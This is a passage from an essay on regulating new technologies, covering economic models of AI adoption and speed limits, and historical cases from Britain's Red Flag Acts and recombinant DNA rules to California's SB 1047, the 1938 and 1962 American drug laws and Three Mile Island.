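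With the paper's chosen inputs, including a 20% starting belief and damage of one to five times output, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. The paper stresses how uncertain the inputs are and doesn't offer these figures as forecasts.

Private firms would adopt the technology faster because they bear only part of the damage. In one of their simulations, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a firm bears the square root of the social damage, so a firm in a sector with δ = 2.25 acts as though δ were 1.5. With the illustrative numbers above, the same assumption implies that 28% of sectors would adopt at a 10% belief, instead of 12.5%, and that all sectors would adopt at a 5% belief, instead of 46%.

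A tax that differed by sector could correct this, but the government would need to know the damage in each sector. A single tax slows adoption without changing which sectors adopt the technology first, and the most profitable uses may be among the most harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until society has learned more, while letting the others decide for themselves whether to use it.

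### Learning by waiting or learning by doing

The main objection to this model is that it assumes society learns simply as time passes. The probability people assign to a disaster falls at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They acknowledge that society might learn more from early use, but leave that case for later work.

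The two-period model in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes the opposite, that harm shows up only through use and is more likely to show up with wider use. If nobody adopts the technology in this model, nobody learns about its harms, so a pause only postpones their discovery.

As an invented example, suppose full use of a technology brings a benefit of 1 per period, but there is a 26% chance that it also does damage of 4. The expected result for one period is 1 − (0.26 × 4) = −0.04, so if the government could learn nothing from use, it would be best never to start. Now suppose that one period of full use reveals whether the technology is harmful, the government can withdraw it if it is, and the next period's results count for 90% of this period's. Starting now is then worth −0.04 + (0.9 × 0.74 × 1), or about 0.63, because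 the value of learning outweighs the small expected loss in the first period.

If adoption is irreversible, full use is a bad bet because society would suffer the damage in the second period too. But using the technology at half scale still has an expected value of about 0.12. If the danger is real, half-scale use reveals it half the time, and if no harm appears, expanding becomes a reasonable gamble. So a pessimist should not always wait, even when adoption is irreversible.

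Gans compares first-period adoption with what it would be if nobody could learn at all. "Optimistic" here means that the expected benefits exceed the expected harm at the start:

| How society learns | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Faster | Slower for an optimist; can be faster for a pessimist |
| By waiting or testing in a laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist; no change for a pessimist |

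The type of harm determines which row applies. The Franklin Institute's quarry experiments helped explain why boilers burst, but no such test would have revealed the smog from millions of cars. Gans says laboratory tests work well when a product behaves the same way in use as in the laboratory, as with medicines and building materials, and less well when the outcome depends on how people respond. For example, a test might show that a chatbot can write a student's essay, but it can't show how schools and students will adapt over several years.

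In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Gans extends the argument to two competing versions of a technology. Regulators can't tell which version is harmful until the technology is in use, so banning one may be expensive and misdirected. In that model, liability after the fact often works better because it makes firms consider possible harm while still letting them experiment. But a fine or a lawsuit can't repair irreversible damage, and, as Shavell argued, liability deters firms less when they are too poor to pay for the harm they cause.

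Gans's case for speed is strongest when governments can and will withdraw a harmful technology, because what people learn by using it protects them only if someone acts on it. The steamboat record gives some reason to doubt that governments will do so, since boilers kept exploding for 14 years before Congress replaced its weak first law.

### Why the answer might be a speed limit

In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), MIT economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo address a different problem. The developer learns more than the regulator, who may not even know what there is to learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy with the best guaranteed result, however the developer's learning turns out.

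They conclude that the regulator should charge the firm a fixed entry fee and let it develop the technology freely up to a hard limit. Below the limit, the firm's self-interest is useful because the firm is keener on development than society is, so any discovery bad enough to make it stop would make society want to stop too. A tax on each further step would interfere with that decision.

The hard limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism". Suppose a safe technology would bring both the firm and society a gain of 10, while a harmful one would cost the firm 10 and society 100. The firm wants to continue if it is more than 50% sure the technology is safe, but society should want it to be about 91% sure. If its confidence is between those two figures, the firm continues because it believes the technology is probably safe. Each year without a disaster can raise its confidence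 a little, so it keeps going without ever becoming sure enough to justify the risk to everyone else. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that under many policies with no hard limit, including a simple tax on development, the results in such cases can be arbitrarily bad.

In the 2024 model, the firm learns only by developing the technology further. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by doing with learning by waiting. Discovering some harms may require both. For example, a side effect might appear only after many people have used a product for several years, so neither a long, small trial nor a quick, large launch would reveal it.

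Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore set a maximum for each date, which limits how quickly a firm can reach higher levels. Under a fixed cap, a firm could jump to the maximum on the first day, and nobody would learn what a slower rollout would have revealed. A regulator might instead allow level 2 this year and plan on level 4 next year, then raise or lower that planned limit as evidence comes in.

The argument that this gives the best guarantee goes roughly as follows:

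1. The regulator works out how fast it would develop the technology itself, using only what it knows, and makes that the limit.
2. If the firm goes as fast as the limit allows, society gets the result the regulator would have chosen.
3. If the firm goes more slowly, it has learned something worrying or wants to keep the option of stopping. Society has more to lose from harm than the firm does, so it benefits from the slower pace too.
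4. No policy can promise more, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't.

They also prove that, for a technology with a finite number of possible levels, this is the only policy that offers the best guarantee and that a regulator would never later want to replace. That matters because firms have little reason to obey a rule they expect the government to abandon. The same kind of limit works if delay also gives safety research more time, although the best speed would differ.

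In the June 2026 version of their paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. This argument is fair given the evidence they had. But years without disaster also encourage weak optimism, so the lack of harm so far cannot by itself show that the confidence is high enough.

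### When the firms hold the information

A regulator could try to learn what it doesn't know by asking the firms. Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, study what happens when the regulator can't check the firms' answers. In the case they study, one established firm dominates the market, and the regulator must approve or prohibit an innovation that would open the market to newcomers. Only the firms know how good the resulting products would be.

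Newcomers earn nothing unless the regulator approves the innovation, so a newcomer that expects to win the new market will recommend approval whether its product is good or harmful. The regulator therefore learns nothing about quality from its advice. The established firm has profits to lose, so it recommends approval only if it would win the new market with a better product than it sells today. This makes its endorsement believable. But the firm also keeps quiet about good innovations that would help its rivals.

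This leads to an odd result about competition. Suppose each firm has a 50% chance of developing a product better than the current one, all firms are equally likely to come out on top, and the regulator is very averse to harm. It then approves only when the established firm recommends it:

| Firms competing | Chance that the best new product beats the current one | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
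| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% |

These percentages are illustrative, but the pattern follows from the model. More competition makes the innovation more valuable but its approval less likely. With enough competitors, a less cautious regulator starts approving innovations by default and makes the opposite mistake of letting some harmful ones through.

Callander and Li use FM radio as their historical example. In the 1930s the dominant American broadcaster, RCA, told regulators that FM signals would interfere with existing AM stations and with television. The regulators could not test this claim, and their restrictions delayed the widespread use of FM for more than a decade. In Callander and Li's model, an honest regulator could have made the same choice, although it looks like regulatory capture.

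The model covers innovations that are hard to reverse and have effects nobody can demonstrate beforehand. It does not cover medicines, for instance, because drug companies can run trials and show regulators the data. A government that can demand test results, or run its own tests, is in a much better position than one that has to choose whom to believe.

### What the models leave out

In all of these models, one government or planner makes the decision. Gans notes that countries can learn from each other's experience, which tempts each to let others run the risky experiments. But competition could also push countries to move faster, because one that slows down alone gives up benefits and may lose its lead, while remaining exposed to any harm that crosses borders. A speed limit that would be best for the whole world might therefore be a poor choice for one country acting alone.

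Callander and Li include lobbying only as advice, leaving out campaign money and other ways firms put pressure on politicians. In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) describes policymakers as in a race with the industry, because firms become a stronger interest group as they grow. If that is right, the basic option-value argument overstates the benefit of waiting. It assumes that the government will still be able to regulate once it knows more, but by then the industry may be strong enough to stop it. Early restrictions can also create interest groups, as the FM case suggests, so political pressure isn't always a reason to act first.

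Koh and Sanguanmoo's limit would be hard to measure in practice. It applies to a single number, the "level" of the technology, which could stand for research, capability or how widely people use it, and real AI systems have no agreed scale of this kind. If a government capped the computing power used to train a model, developers might find ways to get more capability from the same amount. A cap on the number of users might not prevent harm either, since one user could be enough to cause it. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner would also have to estimate the damage in each sector. They think regulators know enough to make a start, citing the high-risk categories in the proposed EU AI Act, but damage is easier to estimate for software that screens job applicants than for a general-purpose model.

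## Early rules: what went wrong and how to make them revisable

The speed limits that Koh and Sanguanmoo propose would work only if officials kept revising them as evidence came in, but governments often leave early rules unchanged for decades. The usual example is Britain's "Red Flag" law, which ended up restricting vehicles that nobody had in mind when Parliament passed it. Much of the popular story, that the law crippled the country's car industry by making a man with a flag walk in front of every car, is wrong.

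### What the Red Flag Acts were for

In the 1860s, most self-propelled vehicles on British roads were traction engines, heavy steam machines that hauled loads and powered ploughs. The Locomotive Act of 1861 limited them to 10 miles per hour in the country and 5 in towns, and let the Home Secretary ban them from an area's roads if local people complained. According to the historian Agnew, daytime bans spread from 1862, until in some places a ploughing engine could not legally go by road from one field to the next.

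The 1865 Act, which introduced the flag, began as an attempt to end these bans. According to Hansard's *Second Reading*, part of the official record of Parliament, its sponsor in the House of Lords complained that they had almost put a stop to "a valuable mode of traction". Lord Kinnaird, who owned two engines and had farms five miles apart, said he would have to give the machines up if they could travel only between midnight and six in the morning. In place of the Home Secretary's bans, Parliament imposed national rules:

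- Each engine needed a crew of three, one of whom walked at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag to warn riders and signal the driver to stop.
- The speed limit fell to 4 miles per hour in the country and 2 in towns.
- Drivers could not sound the whistle at all.

Some opponents thought this too lenient. Hansard records that one member of the Commons tried to block the bill because he thought it would allow engines on narrow roads that could not bear them. *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects* (Marsden, 2015) repeats the popular account that carriage operators and railway companies lobbied for the Act. They may well have wanted strict terms, but in the Lords debate farmers' allies pressed for the bill. Those allies didn't get everything they wanted either. Agnew finds that Cambridge, Dover, London and other places soon imposed new restrictions on when engines could travel.

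The numbers in the Act had little basis. According to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, members of Parliament proposed both 60 and 100 yards as the minimum distance for the man with the flag, and the same two figures as the maximum. One member argued that engines would obstruct London less at ten miles per hour than at two.

The flag frightened horses. According to Hansard, the responsible minister told the Commons in 1878 that everyone agreed it "did more harm than good", and Parliament dropped it that year. But Parliament kept the speed limits and still required an attendant to walk ahead, now at 20 yards. Karl Benz built his first car in the mid-1880s, so the national flag requirement ended before there were any petrol cars.

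The rest of the law still applied to cars, because the 1865 Act covered any road vehicle driven by steam "or any other than Animal Power". In January 1896, a Kent constable stopped William Arnold's imported Benz for having nobody walking in front, among other offences. The fines and costs came to over £4, according to Motor Sport's *Red Flag* (2014). Later that year, Parliament exempted vehicles under three tons from the old Acts and let them travel at up to 14 miles per hour.

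### How much did the Acts hold back British cars?

Marsden quotes a writer who thought the 1865 Act stopped innovation in powered road transport for over a quarter of a century. *The growth of motor traffic* (1963), part of the British government's Buchanan Report, puts the delay to the car at only "a few years". The shorter figure is easier to defend for petrol cars, because barely a decade passed between Benz's first car and the 1896 Act.

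The economic historian Foreman-Peck, in *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car*, makes a good case that those years mattered. Few entrepreneurs will develop a product for a market the law has nearly closed unless they already know the market exists, and by the time they know, firms abroad have a lead. He also notes that Parliament acted quickly once people began to agitate against the law.

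By his count, however, 334 firms entered the car business in Britain between 1895 and 1904, compared with 322 in France and 94 in Germany, where Benz had started. Britain evidently had no shortage of would-be manufacturers once the law changed, although the number of firms doesn't show how many cars they sold. Some business historians give the Acts little weight and blame engineering firms that stayed out of the industry, or that cared more about craftsmanship than production methods.

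The Acts probably delayed British motoring by several years, but nobody has shown that they did lasting damage. They did not drive out the machines they were written for, since perhaps 8,000 threshing engines were using British roads in the 1890s. The harm that is hardest to rule out is that the Acts kept someone from building light steam carriages between 1865 and 1885 by not allowing them a reasonable speed.

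Parliament imposed the flag on a machine it knew fairly well. Its mistake was to define that machine so broadly that the law also covered the very different petrol car twenty years later, and only another Act could change it. The story is now a standard argument against early AI rules, but *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), from the American think tank AEI, wrongly treats the flag as a precaution against the new petrol car.

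### Recombinant DNA: strict rules that loosened quickly

Recombinant DNA research had a better outcome, although scientists knew even less about the danger. They usually spliced foreign genes into the bacterium *E. coli*, which then copied them. Since *E. coli* lives in the human gut, some feared that an altered strain might escape and spread a disease or a cancer-causing gene.

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk, which should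 start strict and change as people learned more.

The U.S. National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned this into guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice (P1) to sealed rooms with airlocks (P4). Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines banned a few kinds of work, including releasing altered organisms into the environment. They bound only institutions that took NIH money, though companies followed them voluntarily.

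These precautions hindered some research. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to fly to a British military laboratory at Porton Down to find a suitable P4 room, and the experiment failed because rat DNA had contaminated the samples. Scientists working with the company Genentech succeeded first that year, using a gene they had built from chemicals, which faced lighter restrictions.

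Meanwhile, specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. NIH scientists then put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found that the DNA was far less infectious in that form than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed the guidelines in January 1979 and again over the next few years, until most experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory care.

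The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the interests of scientists and the new biotechnology companies drove the relaxation of the rules at least as much as the evidence did. She had a point, since biologists played a large part in writing their own rules. But thousands of laboratories have used these methods for half a century without causing a known epidemic, so the decision looks right whatever the motives.

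### Why one set of rules changed and the other did not

The NIH made its first major revision to its recombinant DNA guidelines after two and a half years. Parliament took 13 years to drop the red flag requirement for road locomotives and 31 to free light vehicles from the original speed limits. This was partly because the NIH director could amend the guidelines on the advice of a standing committee, whereas only Parliament could change a number in an Act.

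The two cases also differ, less obviously, in who was there to complain. Biologists worked under the guidelines every day, wanted them relaxed, and could do experiments to show that this was justified. The Locomotive Acts would eventually hurt car makers most, but car makers did not yet exist. The minister settled the 1878 terms with the makers and users of heavy engines, so the revised law suited those engines. The speed of the 1896 repeal fits this explanation, because by then Britain had motorists and would-be manufacturers who stood to gain from it.

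Two cases can't prove a general pattern, but they suggest that a strict early rule is less dangerous when the people it restricts can produce evidence against it, and more dangerous when its definition covers technologies that haven't been invented yet.

### How a threshold goes out of date

California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have come to cover too little, whereas the Locomotive Acts came to cover too much. It would have applied only to AI models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. In 2024 roughly the same models met both tests, but the price of computing was falling, so later models could have exceeded the computing threshold yet cost too little to be covered.

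*Boiler Wrecks* cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the cost of a 10^26-operation training run would drop from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. That is a fall of about 27.5% a year:

- After one year, the same run costs 155 × 0.725 = $112 million, and the bill covers the model.
- After two years, it costs 112 × 0.725 = $81 million, and the bill does not.

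A developer could therefore have trained an equally large model in 2026 without falling under the law. Starting in January 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing figure to exempt more models, but it had no power to lower the $100 million to bring cheaper models back in.

Better training methods cause a separate problem, because they let developers get the same abilities from less computing power. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, with an estimated 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the bill's threshold, for a reported $6.3 million. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) uses DeepSeek to show how quickly the cost test would have become obsolete. R1 is even stronger evidence against relying on computing power, since it would have fallen below the bill's computing threshold even if there had been no cost test. An early draft dealt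 with this problem by also covering any model likely to perform as well as one above the threshold, but legislators removed that clause after industry objected.

The $100 million test has some merit. Winter and Bullock think legislators added it to assure start-ups that the bill would affect only very large businesses, and a model's cost is easier to check than a prediction about its performance. If the leading companies keep spending more on each new model, their newest ones will also stay in scope. A fixed cost threshold therefore works reasonably well for monitoring the leading companies, but it works badly for preventing a particular harm, because a model that could help someone make a weapon is just as dangerous when it costs less than that to train.

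### Tools for changing a rule

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends that governments make revisable rules their default for new technologies. Governments can do this in several ways, most of which have failed at least once.

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. Britain's Motor Car Act of 1903, which raised the speed limit to 20 miles per hour and introduced registration, was due to expire at the end of 1906. Hansard's *The Motor Act* reports that when a member of Parliament suggested letting it expire because drivers ignored it, the minister, John Burns, replied that cars would then have no statutory speed limit. Parliament kept renewing the Act, and the limit lasted 27 years. *To the Limit*, a history of British speed limits, calls it one of the least respected laws the country has had. The 1865 Act also appears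 to have been temporary at some stage, since Hansard lists it in debates on bills to continue expiring laws in 1897, 1902 and 1912.

With a sunset clause, legislators must either renew the whole law or let it all expire. If the law contains anything worth keeping, they renew all of it, including the outdated parts. Separate expiry dates for separate provisions would help, as would an independent report before each vote.

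Scheduled review requires officials to re-examine a rule at fixed intervals, whether or not anyone is complaining. It works when the reviewers can change the rule, as the NIH could. Otherwise it may produce only a report. A parliamentary committee on road locomotives reported in 1873, but the requirement to carry a red flag ahead of them lasted another five years. Review can also update one part of a law and leave the rest out of date, as with the American ozone limit in 1997.

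In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tests a product on a limited number of real customers while the regulator supervises and relaxes some of its usual requirements. Britain's financial regulator opened an influential one in 2016. Sandboxes let officials see a product in use before they write rules for it. But a small, short trial can miss harms that appear only with wide or long use, and a regulator that has helped a firm launch may become reluctant to find fault with it. Sandboxes are also poorly suited to testing products whose worst failures would spread beyond the customers who signed up.

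Legislators can also let an agency change a threshold. Parliament tried a version of this in 1896. According to Hansard, one member urged the Commons to avoid a "hard and fast rule" by leaving the maximum speed in the Act and letting the Local Government Board make regulations beneath it. The Board lowered the limit to 12 miles per hour, but raising it above the Act's maximum of 14 took a new Act in 1903. SB 1047 would have given its agency a similarly one-sided power, which could correct a threshold set wrong in one direction but not in the other.

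Giving agencies wider powers reduces accountability. Winter and Bullock concede that voters have less control over agencies than over legislatures, and that the U.S. Supreme Court has recently limited how much authority Congress can hand over. They would restrict the scope of the agency's power and have elected officials supervise it. They also suggest "if-then" rules, which legislators pass in advance but take effect only after a specified event, such as a test showing that a model has a dangerous ability. Legislators then don't need to hold a new vote during a crisis, provided that the trigger is measurable.

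### Reporting first, and building capacity in advance

Governments can also begin by requiring companies to share information. Winter and Bullock distinguish transparency requirements, which make companies publish their safety policies, from reporting requirements, which make them give a government office details too sensitive to publish. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule for the most advanced AI models, but the next administration abandoned it. Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

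Reporting costs little and gives officials practice with the subject before they have to regulate it. But firms report what they have looked for and choose how to describe it. Winter and Bullock therefore want reporting to be followed by independent audits and by legal protection for employees who disclose serious dangers, even when their employer has broken no law.

These measures are part of a larger strategy called radical optionality. Its proponents start from the possibility that AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within ten years. Nobody knows what such systems will do, so they think detailed restrictions now would probably be bad ones. But hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that waits for clear evidence before it begins will be too late. They would have governments hold back on restrictions for now and spend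 almost without limit on staff, testing and security. The strategy is "radical" in how much it would spend. They argue that if the stakes are that high, a programme with a 95% chance of being wasted is still worth paying for.

It is a sensible answer to the worry that governments will write early rules before they understand the technology. Critics might reply that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them, or that a government could turn those powers on its political opponents. Winter and Bullock leave broad emergency powers out of their proposals because of the second danger. Most of what they do propose, such as testing models and hiring engineers, would be hard to abuse.

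Acting on the preparation is the harder problem. Winter and Bullock argue against cancelling state AI laws before federal ones exist, because the U.S. Congress rarely legislates; only 27 bills became law in 2023. That also weakens their own plan, since a well-staffed agency may recognise a danger early but lack the authority to act, and Congress may not grant it. If-then rules would help, but legislators would have to pass them now, while the danger still looked hypothetical.

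### When temporary rules stay as they are

Britain's railways are the strongest evidence for this worry. Officials there collected accident reports for 49 years before they could force companies to use block signalling. The 20-mile-per-hour limit shows that a light rule can outlive its usefulness as easily as a heavy one.

Defenders of revisable rules can respond by citing the NIH guidelines or the American steamboat inspectors' board of 1852. In both cases a standing body had the expertise to revise the rules and the authority to do so without returning to the legislature, whereas the railway inspectors had only the expertise.

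This answer is more convincing about loosening rules than about tightening them. A company that finds a rule too strict will keep asking for relief because it has money at stake. The people a stricter rule would protect are usually scattered, and many don't know they are at risk. An agency that waits to be asked will therefore tend to hear mainly from companies. One remedy is to start with strict precautions that researchers can relax by producing evidence, as the scientists at Asilomar did. Another is to write the stricter rule in advance and have it take effect automatically unless officials publish their reasons for stopping it. Either would give the work of changing the rule to the people best able to do it, but, as the early car makers found, this doesn't help an industry that doesn't exist yet.

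## How a disaster becomes a law

After a disaster, a safety rule that hardly anyone had been asking for can win support within days. Newspapers name the dead, legislators hold hearings, and a proposal that had sat in committee for years gains votes. But many disasters lead to no law, so the number of deaths can't fully explain why others do.

### Three streams and a short opening

The American political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it, he pictured policymaking as three separate streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem government should fix. In the policy stream, officials, academics and interest groups work out proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. Major change requires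 all three streams to meet during a "policy window", which may be brief.

The remedy often exists before the event that makes people want it. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) argue that it may have to, because attention tends to move on before anyone can design a solution from scratch. Most opportunities to change policy pass without being used.

Between windows, policy can stay the same for decades. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) attributes this partly to "policy monopolies", Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's term for stable arrangements that control how people define an issue and who gets a say in it. For example, as long as everyone regards a type of accident as an engineering problem for the owners to handle, a senator with a safety bill will struggle to get a hearing.

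A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that draws public and political attention to a problem. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the same amount of attention can have very different results. The result depends heavily on whether an organised group is ready to use the attention. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989, Congress had already been arguing about oil-spill liability for more than a decade. It passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later.

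This research suggests that a disaster is most likely to produce a law when the public can see the victims, someone can name a cause, a drafted remedy already exists, and someone in office takes it up. Wiener (2014), in *Recalibrating Risk*, lists an identified victim and an identified villain among the factors that matter. He also suggests that an accident may cause more scandal in a safer society, because people no longer expect it.

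### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the law of 1938

The American drug law of 1938 began as a bill that Senator Royal Copeland introduced in June 1933, more than four years before the disaster that people usually credit for the law. Copeland, a physician, later admitted that he hadn't read the whole bill before introducing it. David Cavers, a law professor who helped draft the bill, described what followed as "a campaign of attrition" in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*.

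The bill's supporters had plenty of evidence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put together an exhibit, which a journalist named the "Chamber of Horrors", of harmful or useless products that were legal under the 1906 law. It included Banbar, a weed extract sold to diabetics, who would die if they took it instead of insulin. But newspapers depended on advertising from medicine companies and mostly ignored the bill. The *New York Times* put the bill on its front page once, because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

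The opponents were better organised, and each group wanted something different. Makers of patent medicines wanted to limit the FDA's power to seize their products. Apple growers wanted the courts to be able to overturn limits on pesticide residues. The Federal Trade Commission lobbied to keep control of advertising, and in 1936 the House of Representatives rejected a compromise on that point by 190 votes to 70. The Senate passed a new version in March 1937, but the House again did nothing.

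In the summer of 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee heard that customers wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug that worked very well against streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but did not test its toxicity, and that the law did not require it to. The company began shipping Elixir Sulfanilamide in early September. *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, in The Scientist, reports that it killed 71 adults and 34 children.

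Nearly all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists searched for the rest of Massengill's elixir. They and local officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The FDA could legally seize the product only because the name "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no power to seize it.

All four conditions now held. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy* recounts that one mother wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt about her daughter's death, and that photographs of a six-year-old victim helped people see who had died. The cause was one solvent in one company's product. The bill was already waiting in the House. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, immediately told the public that the existing law was inadequate, and he connected the elixir to other drugs that were still blinding and killing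 people.

Cavers thought the disaster could well have happened under any of the earlier drafts of the pending bill. Those drafts would have given the FDA better grounds for seizing the elixir, but only once it was on sale. Copeland and Representative Virgil Chapman therefore proposed a new requirement, and Congress added a version of it to the bill. Under that version, a company could not sell a new drug across state lines until it had sent the government evidence that the drug was safe. If officials did not object, usually within 60 days, it could start selling the drug. This clause took effect as soon as Roosevelt signed the law on June 25, 1938, while most of the rest took effect a year later.

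The drafters' task in 1933 was to improve the law within the existing system, in which the FDA mostly acted after a violation. Looking back in 1938, Cavers thought a general licensing system could not have passed Congress, and he doubted that the science was ready for one. So the disaster made possible a stronger kind of rule for new drugs than the original bill contained. It helped the rest of the bill much less. In March 1938, five months after the deaths, Congress gave control of drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission. The apple growers kept fighting until June, and got a clause into the House bill so damaging that the Agriculture Secretary said he would rather keep the old law. Negotiators from the two houses then softened the clause.

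It is less clear how much credit the public deserves. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin, 2007) uses the 1938 Act to examine the common story that a tragedy causes a public outcry, which forces politicians to act. This story is the main rival to the theory of regulatory capture. According to the FDA's own history, the outcry propelled the bill through Congress. But Cavers reported that five months after the law passed, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill. People knew about the elixir but not much about the legislation. Officials and a few legislators had to connect the two, and Cavers thought that some law, probably a weaker one, would have passed anyway.

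### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

The 1938 clause proved useful in 1960, when the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept asking for more. Each request restarted the 60-day review period. By late 1961, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects. It affected about 10,000 babies worldwide, but officials later counted only 17 in the United States.

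Those American cases were possible because of a gap in the 1938 Act. Under the Act, the FDA in practice did not supervise drug testing on humans, according to a Cato Institute analysis. Merrell had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over a thousand doctors for supposed trials, and many patients did not know that the drug was experimental.

A bill was again already in Congress when the disaster became news. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices since 1959, and his bill of April 1961 would have required companies to license their patented drugs to competitors after three years. It would also have required evidence that drugs worked. By June 1962 his opponents had taken out much of it. On July 15 the *Washington Post* published the story of Kelsey and thalidomide, and President John F. Kennedy signed a drug law 87 days later.

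The final law addressed what had gone wrong with thalidomide. Companies now had to wait for the FDA's approval, instead of going ahead if the agency didn't respond. The FDA gained authority over human trials, and researchers generally had to get patients' consent. The law also required companies to prove that their drugs were effective. That requirement came from Kefauver's original bill and had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The scandal was not enough to get his patent proposal passed, which was about prices.

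The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the effectiveness rule had more than halved the number of new drugs while doing little to improve their quality. This is a serious objection, since patients can die if nobody develops the drug they need. But when the FDA later reviewed about 3,400 products approved before 1962, it found roughly 30% ineffective. So there was good evidence for the rule, but Congress passed it because of a scandal about something else.

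Thalidomide also shows that a disaster abroad can lead to a law at home. Most of the victims were in Europe, and Americans largely escaped harm, but newspapers could still print photographs of affected children and name the woman who had kept the drug off the American market.

### Disasters that change little, and laws for the last accident

Governments can respond to a crisis without changing much. *Policy Shock*, by Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, describes responses to major crises that range from cosmetic gestures to much stricter standards. In 1988 a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, disabled about a tenth of the early internet in under a day. It led to the first computer emergency response team, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026), but not to safety rules for software.

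The 2017 data breach at Equifax, an American credit bureau, had a known culprit and about 147 million victims. Congress made credit freezes free but passed no general law on data security. Most victims couldn't see what they had lost and might never suffer from it, and legislators had no bereaved families to invite to hearings.

Other disasters produce a law that fits the last accident too closely. The *Titanic* sank in 1912 with too few lifeboats, and in 1915 Congress required ships to carry more. That July the *Eastland*, a top-heavy excursion ship whose owners had just added lifeboats and rafts, rolled over at its dock in Chicago, and more than 800 people died. The historian George Hilton blamed the extra weight, although the ship had nearly capsized before. The law addressed the lifeboat shortage, but nobody had checked how it would affect less stable ships.

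### Was the reaction to Three Mile Island excessive?

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped, and people nearby received an average dose well below that of a chest X-ray. Most later studies found no clear increase in cancer, though a 1997 study by the epidemiologist Steve Wing and colleagues reported one.

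After the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for about a year, then ordered changes to training, control rooms and emergency planning. Critics regard this as a costly overreaction to an accident that probably killed nobody. Builders had to redesign half-finished plants, which delayed them by years and made them much more expensive. The commission did not allow construction of another new reactor to start until 2012. Much of the electricity came instead from coal, which kills far more people in normal operation.

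But the accident can't explain most of that gap. Before 1979, utilities had already cancelled dozens of reactors and nearly stopped ordering new ones, because electricity demand was growing more slowly and construction costs were rising.

Defenders of the stricter rules also argue that regulators should judge an accident by more than the harm it did. The same type of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio in 1977, but the warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission concluded that such failings made an accident of this kind eventually inevitable. American reactors have since become much more reliable, running at about 90% of capacity by the early 2000s, up from under 60% around 1980, though better management and changes in the electricity market also contributed.

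The changes to training and the sharing of warnings seem well justified, since the accident exposed weaknesses in both. Redesigning half-built plants is harder to justify. Birkland's work helps explain why the argument never ended. The harm was invisible, so one side could say that the safety systems had worked and the other that the country had been lucky.

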